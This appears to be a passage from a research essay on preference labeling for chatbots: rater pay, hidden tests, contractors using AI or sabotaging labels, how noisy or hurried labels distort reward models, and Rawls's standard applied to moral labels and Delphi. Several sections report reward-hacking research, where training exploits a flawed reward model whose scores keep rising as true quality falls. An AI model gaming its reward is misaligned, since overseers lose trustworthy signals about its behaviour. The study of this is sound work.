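How a bonus depends on the score also affects effort. With a single pass mark, a rater who is above it can relax until they only just expect to pass, so adding tests improves effort less than an employer might hope. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that pay which rises steadily with the score gets closer to the ideal outcome as the number of tests grows. Quadrupling the number of tests cuts the remaining shortfall to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half under a pass mark. The proof assumes that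 raters know how their effort affects their score, which is optimistic because few data workers say they understand the standards they must meet.

### What higher pay buys

In the model, doubling the rate per label while keeping the penalty the same increases what raters gain by rushing, so higher pay may not make them more careful. The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported that higher pay on Mechanical Turk led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated. A quota, which pays for a set amount of finished work, produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

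*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that pay can improve quality when extra effort makes a difference. In the experiment, 1,000 people proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted spelling mistakes, and received a base pay of $0.50. Some could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the typos that others had found, and they caught 1.3 more typos on average than people offered no bonus. Giving everyone the extra dollar had the same effect, but cost $1.50 per person instead of about $0.97.

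Ho and colleagues also told some participants that finding a single typo would guarantee their pay. Among participants not offered a bonus, those given this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the pay and gets a lower approval rating. Removing that risk made people less careful, though the guarantee may also have suggested that one typo was enough. This is awkward for anyone who wants to apply Rawls to paid work, since immunity from consequences seems to have made inquiry less careful.

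The bonus had to be large enough to notice. Across the amounts they tested, each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found, while a five-cent bonus did almost nothing. This may explain why other experiments found no effect. Shaw and colleagues offered only three cents. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that bonus size made no difference by itself, although changing it between two similar tasks did. But the smallest bonus in that study was already four times the base pay, according to Ho and colleagues, so it may have been enough to get people's full effort.

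Bonuses also helped people spot differences between images, but didn't improve their transcriptions of handwriting or accented speech. In the proofreading and image tasks, people who spent longer did better, though this may be because careful people take longer. In the transcription tasks, extra time made no visible difference. People already got about 95% of the handwritten words right, and with accented speech they were probably limited by what they could make out.

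Preference labeling probably includes tasks of all these kinds. Finding a wrong figure in a summary resembles proofreading, so a bonus for accuracy could well help. Guessing what a court will do, which a rater can't look up, is more like straining to understand an accent. If two careful people still disagree about the man's request after checking everything, an employer who pays for the "right" answer must first decide which of them is right.

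### Chatbots and coin tosses

A rater can also save time by having a chatbot do the work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had been removed from projects for this. One said it happened "all the time". Another had used AI and showed Cox what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

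Hidden tests may do little to prevent chatbot use. Suppose a chatbot lets a rater finish a label in one minute and pass 95% of the tests. With the $32 penalty, that rater earns about $25 an hour, compared with about $6 for either of the honest raters in the table. So a harsher penalty for failing clear tests makes using a chatbot pay better than rushing honestly. The employer has to detect AI use in some other way.

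According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work that comes back very quickly. The first two signs are useful when raters write critiques, but not when they only choose between two answers, because there is no writing to check. Speed is then the only sign left. It also casts suspicion on honest raters who read fast, and a rater can disguise it by waiting before submitting.

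Nobody outside the companies knows how common the practice is. One of Cox's sources said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which doesn't give a rate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found little sign of AI agents on most survey platforms. About 16% of the data from Mechanical Turk looked automated, though the article attributes this mainly to older scripted bots. Answering surveys is different work from rating chatbots, but the result is a reason not to assume that most paid online judgments now come from machines.

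A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Clear tests should be good at catching both. In the model, someone who tosses a coin every 15 seconds earns $90 an hour with a $5 penalty but nothing with a $20 one. Someone who always picks the worst answer would fail almost every test. Cox does not say whether this contractor faced any such tests.

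Better pay might not have stopped this contractor, who wanted to sabotage the training. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* says pay on some of OpenAI's projects has reportedly exceeded $50 an hour, but it doesn't say what any of Cox's sources earned. The contractor also doubted that their choices mattered much when hundreds of others were rating too. Most raters have no reason to care which answer wins, but this one had a reason unrelated to the terms of pay.

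### Hourly pay without a timer

A rater paid a flat $15 an hour, with no time limit or speed score, gains nothing by finishing quickly. This changes how large a penalty has to be to deter careless work. The wage doesn't itself make raters careful, though, and the proofreading experiment suggests that people who feel certain of their pay may do less.

The table uses the same invented tests as before, which carry a $5 penalty and make up 5% of items. It assumes that a rater who takes ten minutes passes as many tests as one who takes four.

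| Minutes per label | Rater's hourly earnings after penalties | Wages for one label, before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.25 | $0.25 |
| 4 | $14.81 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $14.93 | $2.50 |

Under the piece rate, haste was more than three times as profitable as care, even with a $5 penalty. Under the hourly wage, the same penalty makes care more profitable, and any smaller penalty would too if it made up for the extra effort. A $1 penalty would reduce the cost of disagreeing with the expected majority on the ex-wife's address from 64 cents to two cents. An employer who switches from piece rates to hourly pay can therefore discourage carelessness largely without making raters afraid to disagree with the majority.

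The main drawback is the price, since 10,000 labels at four minutes each cost $10,000 in wages, twice as much as at the invented piece rate of $0.50. Raters also have a reason to idle, because one who spends six minutes reading the news before each four-minute judgment earns slightly more than one who doesn't. Ho and colleagues cite Edward Lazear's study of a company that installed car windows, where workers' performance improved significantly after it switched from hourly pay to pay per unit. But careless work is harder to detect in preference labels than in window fitting, because a careless label looks like any other, while a customer will probably notice a badly fitted window.

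Idling wastes money but doesn't necessarily make the label worse. An employer can tolerate some idling and look for excess by comparing a rater's average time over several weeks with the times in an untimed trial. If the average became a target, raters would have a reason to hurry again. It would be safer to talk to a rater whose average is unusually high, since they may be reading the news or may be the only one looking up what the court will do.

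## How hurried labels affect the trained model

An employer with a fixed budget can buy a few slow labels or many quick ones. The quick ones may be the better purchase if haste causes random errors, because pooling many labels reduces them. But if haste pushes many raters the same way (a shared shift), pooling only makes a wrong result look more certain.

### One slow label or several quick ones

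In the earlier drift-diffusion example, an unhurried rater picked their preferred answer to a hard item 82% of the time and a hurried rater 68%. Suppose all raters would prefer the same answer if they had time, and hurried raters make mistakes independently. The majority of three hurried raters would then pick that answer about 76% of the time. This is the chance that all three pick it (0.68³, or 31%) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.68² × 0.32, or 44%).

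| Labels on one comparison | Right on the hard item | Right on the easy item |
|---|---|---|
| One slow label | 82% | 99.8% |
| One quick label | 68% | 95.3% |
| Majority of three quick labels | 76% | 99.4% |
| Majority of five quick labels | 81% | 99.9% |

The slow decision on the hard item takes about 3.5 times as long as the quick one, so an employer can buy three or four quick labels for the price of one slow label. A fourth quick label adds nothing, because the majority vote is still 76% accurate when ties are broken by a coin toss. The slow label is therefore better value on hard items, but the choice hardly matters on easy ones.

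The advantage fades if the employer can collect many labels on the same comparison. Eleven slow labels and 39 quick ones take about the same deciding time, and either majority is right about 99% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) helps explain why. Xing models each label as a signal whose strength depends on the rater's attention, and proves that halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two close answers is better. In the drift-diffusion model, halving the bound on a very close item also cuts the deciding time per label to about a quarter, so the two effects nearly balance.

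But these times leave out reading, and including it shifts the comparison back in favour of slow labels. Three raters need about 13 minutes in total to read two 500-word answers, while one rater needs 4.4 minutes. Quick raters could save that time by skipping the last paragraphs, but then they would all miss whatever is in them, and their mistakes would no longer be independent.

Most developers buy one label per comparison and combine the labels by training a reward model on them. If every comparison were like the hard item, a reward model trained on slow labels would score the better answer 1.5 above the worse one, and a model trained on quick labels would score it 0.75 above. The ranking would be the same, and a developer who knew about the smaller gap could correct for it by halving the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the gap's effect depends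 on its ratio to the penalty.

### When some differences are easier to miss

Xing shows that this reassuring result depends on raters paying equal attention to every comparison. If some differences are easier to miss than others, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when most raters judge each pair correctly.

Suppose hurried raters compare three summaries of the landlord's letter (the summaries are invented, and the percentages follow from an example of Xing's). Summary A, the best, is accurate and complete, but gives the new rent only in its last line. Summary B opens with the correct rent but omits the tenant's right to object. Summary C, the worst, opens with the wrong rent. Raters comparing B with C immediately see two different rents and check the letter, so 88% choose B. A's advantages come near the end, where hurried raters barely look, so only 60% choose A over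 B and only 60% choose A over C.

All three majorities are correct, yet a reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, scoring A at about 0.98, B at 1.11 and C at 0. The model gives each summary a single score, so B's easy win over C raises B's score, while A's narrow win over C keeps A's down. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a more flexible model helps, because a small difference in quality and a large one that raters overlooked can produce the same labels.

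It is hard to say how often this happens. Xing looked for a trace of it in 15,001 votes comparing 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, the differences around any loop of chatbots would add up to zero. Instead, about 4.2% of the variation was circular, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that mixing many prompts and voters could also have caused it.

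### When haste misleads everyone

Suppose hurried raters favor the answer that sounds more confident, and that answer is the worse one. Each rater picks the better answer only 45% of the time (an invented figure). The majority is right 43% of the time with three raters, 37% with 11, and only about 16% with 101. With 1,001 raters, the majority would almost never be right, but an employer who judged quality by panel size would trust that panel most.

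In some datasets, most of the human labels are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward in two robot-control datasets and found that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradicted it. However, judging a simulated robot's movements is very different from judging a chatbot's answers, and no evidence links these errors to haste.

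A shared shift can affect a reward model even if it doesn't push accuracy below half, because the fitted scores also depend on the size of the majority. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace the effect of such a shift on the trained model for distressed raters, and the same algebra applies to hurried ones.

Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give in a hurry, and let d be the amount by which haste raises the chance of picking the more confident answer. If unhurried raters pick that answer with probability p, the pooled probability is

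(1 − f)p + f(p + d) = p + fd

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use f = 0.20 and d = 0.15, which together move the pooled preference by 0.03. If a pair would otherwise divide raters evenly, the share choosing the confident answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The reward model therefore fits a difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, instead of the correct value of zero.

The next step is to train the language model on these scores, with a penalty of strength k for drifting. If training works ideally, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward / k), so the shift multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.12/k). The table assumes that the model would otherwise write the confident and the plain answer equally often.

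| Penalty strength k | Factor by which the odds rise | How often the model writes the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

When k is 1, the model favours the confident answer exactly as often as the raters did. A weaker penalty turns a three-point lean among raters into a strong preference in the model, but it also magnifies well-founded preferences. If careful raters prefer the plain answer 73% of the time, its score is about 1 higher, and an error of 0.12 won't reverse that. The error does the most damage where the two answers are otherwise about equal and the same cue recurs across many prompts.

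This is a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no measured effect of this kind and say its size in real systems has yet to be measured. The value of d for haste could be much smaller than 0.15, or it could be positive for some types of prompt and negative for others.

There is stronger evidence that training can exploit a flaw in the reward. In synthetic experiments from 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a larger model, which they treated as the true reward. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, the imperfect model's scores kept rising after the larger model's had begun to fall. The experiments did not involve tired or hurried people, but they show why a developer can't treat rising scores as evidence that the labels were sound.

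### Finding a shared shift

A developer who suspects this kind of shift could look for it in the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues advise flagging unusually fast labels for review. This would catch a rater who rushes while others take their time, but it would miss the effect of a timer that hurries everyone, because no label would then look unusually fast.

Comparing hurried and unhurried labels on the same pairs is more promising. A project needs about 175 labels of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points on pairs that split annotators evenly. If it instead compares the whole mixed dataset with unhurried labels, the shift shrinks to three points, and it needs about 4,400 labels from each.

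Both numbers assume independent raters, but people who share a contractor, a timer and a set of instructions may not be independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a standard correction for this. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, their labels estimate the average preference only about as precisely as those of 48 independent raters would. The correlation affects the chance of noticing the shift, but not the shift itself. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate chatbots.

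### Experiments with swapped labels

Researchers who study label noise usually create it themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method of picking a fixed share of pairs at random and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. This imitates random error, so most studies don't test what happens when time pressure shifts annotators' labels in the same direction.

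The hurried rater's results are easy to compare with these experiments. The drop from 82% to 68% on the hard item is like swapping about 22% of the slow rater's labels, chosen at random. On the easy item, the equivalent is under 5%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on unseen comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were. On those figures, haste like that in the hard example would shrink the smaller model's gap by more than half, and a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice.

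Wu also found that the noise made the scores follow length more closely. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped. The swaps were random and did not favour long answers. Random errors probably obscure subtle differences in quality first, so the reward model relies more on cruder cues such as length. If so, even mistakes that cancel out across raters can bias the trained model.

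The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Hurried annotators also make most of their errors on close comparisons. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas random errors from haste can at worst make a label no more reliable than a coin toss. The experiment is closer to a case where annotators' judgments all shift in the same direction, but only on the hard items.

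Another experiment replaced some of the labels with random ones, about half of which are right by luck. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test:

| Share of training labels that were random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Randomizing half the labels swaps about a quarter of them, a slightly higher error rate than the hurried rater's on hard items, and it lowered the model's score by less than nine points. A real project also has easy items, so random errors from this much haste would probably lower its score less. Accuracy on safety questions stayed high unless all the labels were random, perhaps because most of the test's safety questions have a clear answer. The result is therefore less reassuring for a less clear-cut request, like the one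 for the ex-wife's address.

Moderate random noise therefore seems to do limited harm to a reward model's accuracy. Wu cites earlier research that found reward models robust until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. But Liu, Wang and colleagues cite experiments on summaries and dialogue in which the trained language model's performance was highly sensitive to noise. Both findings can be true, because a reward model may still rank most pairs correctly while its scores become a worse guide for training.

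The "clean" labels in these tests are also noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and Wu's 50 human participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Some of this is presumably honest disagreement, but Wu still added errors to labels that already contained many. The first 10% of errors might do more harm to a carefully labelled set.

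### From the reward model to the answers

Few of these experiments measure the effect on a language model's answers, and Wu's does so only partly. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection improved the answers, and with half the labels swapped it was no better than choosing at random. Even so, the corrupted reward models gave their picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

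Training can change what the model writes, so it can have a larger effect than picking from 64 finished answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that training amplifies a reward model's errors, and that noise is concentrated on ambiguous prompts. *CleanRM* (2026) also treats noise as varying from one comparison to the next, and proposes training on many noisy labels and a few clean ones. This would suit an employer who can afford slow labels on only a small part of the data. The clean labels would have to come from raters with enough time, or they would contain the same shift as the rest.

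The strongest warning about noise comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where software checks answers against a key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models with different shares of wrong answers in the key and found no safe level. Accuracy was measurably lower when 20% to 30% of the key's answers were wrong, and methods designed to cope with noise did not restore it. The result applies only loosely to preference training, because a disputed preference label, unlike a wrong answer in an algebra key, may not be an error.

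We found no study that traces the effect of raters' time limits on a trained model's behaviour. The closest is the ResponseRank test described earlier, which used real raters' response times, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not assign time limits and left the training of a large language model to future work. Companies would struggle to trace the effect from their ordinary records. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, developers combine labels from different raters, and often from AI, so it is hard to attribute a fault in the finished model to any one source.

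An experiment could avoid this by keeping the two groups' labels separate. Researchers would randomly assign raters either three or ten minutes per comparison, train one reward model on each set of labels, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. People with plenty of time would then compare the two language models' answers and check the answers for factual errors.

The researchers would need to compare models trained on hurried and unhurried labels twice, first with equal numbers of labels and then with equal spending on wages. In the first test, each model is trained on 10,000 labels, so any difference comes from the quality of the labels. In the second, which reflects the choice an employer faces, the budget for 10,000 ten-minute labels buys about 33,000 three-minute ones. If the model trained on hurried labels does worse in the first test but catches up in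 the second, its raters' errors were mostly random. If it still writes more confident answers that are no more accurate, the extra 23,000 labels have not removed a shift in judgment that the hurried raters share.

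## Whether a preference label must be a considered judgment

There is no answer key for the request to find an ex-wife's address, so a developer can't check a label on it the way software checks an algebra answer. But the developer can find out how the rater worked. The main reason to apply Rawls's standard to moral labels is that when no one can verify a verdict directly, the circumstances in which someone reached it are among the best evidence of its quality.

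### What Delphi took from Rawls

The Allen Institute for AI based its Delphi system on Rawls's 1951 article. Delphi outputs a moral verdict on a short description of a situation, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, their paper on Delphi, describes Rawls's procedure as "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people".

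The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds that Rawls imagined presenting moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns in their answers, which was unrealistic with the technology of his time.

Rawls wanted many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. He also wanted to keep the investigator's principles out of the data, and Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason for training on examples instead of rules. But *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* excludes hypothetical cases and doesn't propose presenting scenarios to anyone. It relies on the judgments people make from day to day, including those embodied in common-sense morality and legal procedure. The main text of the journal version of Jiang and colleagues' paper never mentions Rawls's seven conditions, although it notes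 that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in similar studies.

Jiang and colleagues also say that Rawls later amended his method so that principles could correct prejudices shared by the crowd, but Rawls already allowed a principle to override some considered judgments in his 1951 article.

"Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment" built its Norm Bank from existing datasets, without direct access to the original raters. This left little chance to apply Rawls's conditions, which select judgments by how people made them. Software then generated more entries from the existing ones. For example, it turned the statement that it is kind to protect the feelings of others into the statement that it is rude to do so, and labeled the new statement as one to disagree with. The Norm Bank's 1.7 million entries therefore don't each record a person weighing a case.

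Some of the cases began as real conflicts, since much of the material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. These disputes are closer to what Rawls wanted than invented dilemmas are, but only one party describes them, and a situation in the Norm Bank may be as short as "not wanting to share your feelings in public".

Three crowdworkers voted on whether each of Delphi's answers to unseen examples was plausible, and the answers matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. Nobody knows which of those judgments were considered, so a mismatch could be Delphi's mistake or the crowdworkers'.

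### The weight of an ox

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, doubted that the judgments were as diverse as the Delphi researchers claimed. Most raters were white and American in the original datasets that reported who the raters were, and the critics saw no sign that anyone had asked the raters about their moral attitudes. The journal version of the Delphi paper acknowledges that the judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the US.

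Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that it is a category error to treat morality as something that can be estimated by averaging a crowd's answers. More diverse raters would not answer this deeper objection. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, because the ox had a weight that someone could measure. The average moral view often reflects the status quo, and Talat and colleagues cite the prejudice against Roma people that most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. They also argue that a system that outputs moral verdicts can't merely describe opinion, since a verdict is a claim about what ought to happen.

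The Delphi researchers can reply that they only predict what people would say, and their website warned visitors not to use the outputs as advice. The developer of a chat assistant cannot give the same reply, because a reward model is meant to change what the assistant does.

The objection applies less to Rawls, who never treated the average as the right answer and required principles to win acceptance through criticism and open discussion. Talat and colleagues likewise think that moral views develop through debate and that people must be able to contest them. Collecting more careful labels would not satisfy them, because a reward model fitted to considered judgments still outputs a score, which people cannot argue with.

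### Comparisons that are not moral

Most comparisons have nothing to do with justice. A rater picking the clearer of two accurate summaries of a landlord's letter doesn't need to consider the landlord's interests. Delphi's training data mixed moral questions with ones that weren't moral. Its output for "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which, as Talat and colleagues point out, is hardly a moral judgment. A rater needs to know about allergies to answer that, and imagining competing interests won't help.

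Requiring considered judgments only for moral comparisons is difficult because nobody can reliably identify those comparisons in advance. A comparison of two summaries, for example, may raise a moral question because one leaves out a tenant's right to object. A project could let raters flag such comparisons and take longer over them, provided that flagging didn't reduce their pay.

Careful reading also matters for comparisons that don't involve moral judgment. A developer has reason to want raters to read a summary before calling it accurate, even without a theory of ethics. Rawls chose several of the competent judge's traits, such as knowledge and an open mind, because they help people find things out in any field.

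### Intuitive verdicts and quick ones

Rawls wanted judgments that people reach without systematically applying a moral theory, and a short time limit gives annotators little time to apply one. One could therefore argue that hurried labels are better evidence than slow ones.

Rawls calls a verdict intuitive because of what determines it, not how quickly it is reached. An intuitive verdict can follow a long inquiry, and a short time limit mainly reduces the time for that inquiry.

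A tight time limit wouldn't stop the rater from applying a principle, because a crude one takes only seconds to apply. Applying "Refuse anything that could hurt someone" is much quicker than weighing the man's interest in serving papers against the woman's safety. I'd expect a tight limit to make raters rely more on rules like this, though none of the experiments on haste described above tested that.

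A more careful version of the argument would let raters read and check for as long as they needed, and limit only the time they took to choose. Rawls gives no support for this limit, since he allows reflection before the verdict. It would probably do little harm, though, because experiments with dilemmas found that deadlines did not reliably shift people's verdicts. A developer who worries that raters are theorising could ask them how they decided, just as Rawls relied on introspection to detect the conscious use of principles.

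### Raters who follow a guideline

If a project's guideline is to refuse every request to locate a private individual, a rater who applies it to a request for the address of the user's ex-wife fails Rawls's seventh condition, even after an hour's thought, because that condition excludes judgments reached by consciously applying a principle. The label need not be a considered judgment in this case. It records a decision under someone else's rule, and a developer should judge it by whether the rater applied the rule correctly. The rater still has to pay attention, since the user might turn out to want the address of her business.

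The objection doesn't apply to every rule a rater might think of. Rawls allows common-sense rules, so a rater can still make a considered judgment after reflecting that people who move away in secret usually have a reason.

Labels made under a guideline also have a use in Rawls's method. He tests a set of principles by checking whether applying them produces the same verdicts that people reached without them. A developer could test a guideline the same way, by comparing labels made under it with labels made without it.

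Suppose 100 raters judge 50 requests with the guideline and another 100 judge the same requests without it, all with plenty of time. If the two groups' majority judgments match on 45 requests, the guideline agrees with most of these people's own judgments. The other five show where it may need an exception, perhaps for an adopted adult looking for his birth mother. If all 200 raters had used the guideline, they might have agreed on every request, but this would show only that they could follow it.

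### Invented and difficult cases

Developers often write prompts themselves to probe a model's weaknesses, and they favour difficult ones. Taken literally, Rawls's call for real and fairly easy cases would rule out much of the data developers use to make models safer.

Some invented cases still have the familiarity Rawls wanted. Among the hypothetical situations that Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi, "ignoring a phone call from my friend with whom I just had a fight" is familiar to almost everyone, but "exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child" is not. An invented prompt that closely resembles what users ask may be good enough, although the rater still knows that nothing depends on the verdict.

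Talat and colleagues add that a line of text leaves out context that can change a moral judgment. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it. This is a serious problem for Delphi, where a few words describe an event. It is a smaller problem for chatbot comparisons, because a request to a chatbot is itself text and the rater can see as much of the conversation as the model had when it answered.

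Rawls left difficult cases for later. His third test of a principle is whether it can settle them in a way that nearly all competent judges accept after discussion. He compares this to testing a scientific theory by whether it predicts previously unknown facts. A reward model also extends old verdicts to new cases, but without that discussion.

A developer who followed Rawls would therefore collect labels mainly on requests where careful people feel fairly sure. They would send the hard requests to a group that could argue about them and would need hours for each. This would be expensive per request, but the group might only have to settle a few dozen.

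### Correcting the labels afterwards

Some might say that it hardly matters if some labels are hasty, because labels are only a first input that developers can later correct with written principles. Rawls's fourth test seems to support this view, since it allows a principle to prevail over a considered judgment.

The Delphi project offers some evidence that later correction can work. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, and did worst on groups defined by wealth or class. After further training on judgments about queries from the public, many about race or gender, the failure rate fell to 0.7%.

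Combining Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged queries designed to make the system fail, but lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

However, crowdworkers also made the extra judgments in the first experiment. They saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. A worker in a hurry could easily have let a bad answer stand, so this correction also depended on careful raters.

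Rawls also puts his fourth test after the other three because he thinks errors in considered judgments are best found by comparing them with principles that have already passed the earlier tests. Those tests include whether a principle fits considered judgments in general. If a developer has only hurried labels, a principle gains little authority by fitting them, though it may have authority from elsewhere, as human rights do.

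Rawls adds that when a principle prevails over a judgment, it is desirable to find out why the judgment went wrong. The cause might be a factual mistake or a narrow bias. Developers have a practical reason to record how raters worked, because without that record they have much less evidence for deciding whether to revise the principle or the labels. Suppose a principle forbids helping anyone to trace a former partner, but most labels favour helping a man who asks for this. If the raters had three minutes each, haste is a plausible explanation and the developer can reasonably keep the principle. If they had as long as they wanted and looked up the law, the principle may be too broad, since a father may need to serve custody papers.

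### Calm people can be prejudiced

Rawls's conditions remove some causes of bad judgment, but a person who is neither rushed nor upset can still hold a lifelong prejudice. A rater with plenty of time, an hourly wage and nothing at stake may be prejudiced and feel quite certain.

This is related to an old dispute about whether Rawls's method does more than tidy up existing opinions. According to O'Neil, R. M. Hare accused Rawls of relying on intuition and of subjectivism, the view that moral truth depends on what people happen to think, and Peter Singer accused him of subjectivism and relativism. O'Neil replies that Rawls relies on judgments that command a consensus, not on intuitions as such. Objectivity, in ethics as in science, then requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. He also argues that any method has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. If competent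 judges in different societies had nothing in common, which he thinks unlikely, he would accept the resulting relativism.

A consensus can be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age often seems absurd to the next, and give the defence of slavery as an example. Delphi shows that a system trained on crowd judgments can have the same fault. According to the Carnegie Council, a non-profit concerned with ethics, visitors soon got it to produce racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and Delphi's website carried a disclaimer within days.

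Rawls's best defence is that some of his requirements have little to do with calm. He requires, for example, that a competent judge be sympathetic and try to allow for bias, and that the verdict be stable across times and places. A prejudice against Roma people that is common in one region should fail the stability requirement because competent judges elsewhere would reject it, but a prejudice that all competent judges share would pass.

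Raters from a single country can't provide this check, however slowly they work. Rawls criticised ideologies that claim only one race or class can know what is just, and he defined competence by traits found in people everywhere. A developer who accepted this would have to pay for wider recruitment as well as longer time limits.

Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that requiring agreement makes considered judgments nearly unanimous by definition, and concludes that Rawls's method mostly justifies what people already accept. Rawls hoped that principles drawn from agreed cases would settle disputed ones, but those principles must also satisfy nearly all competent judges.

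Alican suggests the term "sensible moral judgment" for a moral judgment that meets all of Rawls's conditions except stability. The category is useful for annotation. If careful raters split 50 to 50 over the ex-wife's address, none of their labels is a considered judgment, but those labels are still much better evidence of what people think than 100 labels from raters who skimmed the request.

### Where the standard fits

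If a developer uses the labels as evidence of what is right, Rawls's standard suits moral comparisons on which careful people would largely agree once they knew the facts. Suppose the man mentions, in the middle of a long message, that a court has ordered him to stay away from his ex-wife. Almost anyone who reads that sentence and thinks about her safety will favour the refusal, but a hurried rater may miss the sentence. Time, attention and freedom from penalties are likely to improve the label in this case, so a developer can reasonably insist on them.

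Rawls's standard is too strict for comparisons of style or fact, where raters need not hear competing interests, and for labels that apply a written guideline, which need not be intuitive. It is also too strict for moral questions that divide careful people. For those questions, a developer can drop the requirement that raters agree but keep the others, including that each rater gives the same answer on another day. The labels will then show how opinion divides, but someone will still have to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

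For some labels, even the full standard for a considered judgment is too weak. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to word an advertisement so that Roma families won't apply. Raters from a region where most people share the prejudice could read both answers carefully, feel sure of their choice, agree with one another and make the same choice a month later. Giving them more time would not help, so the developer would need raters from elsewhere, including Roma raters, and a published rule against discrimination that users could challenge.
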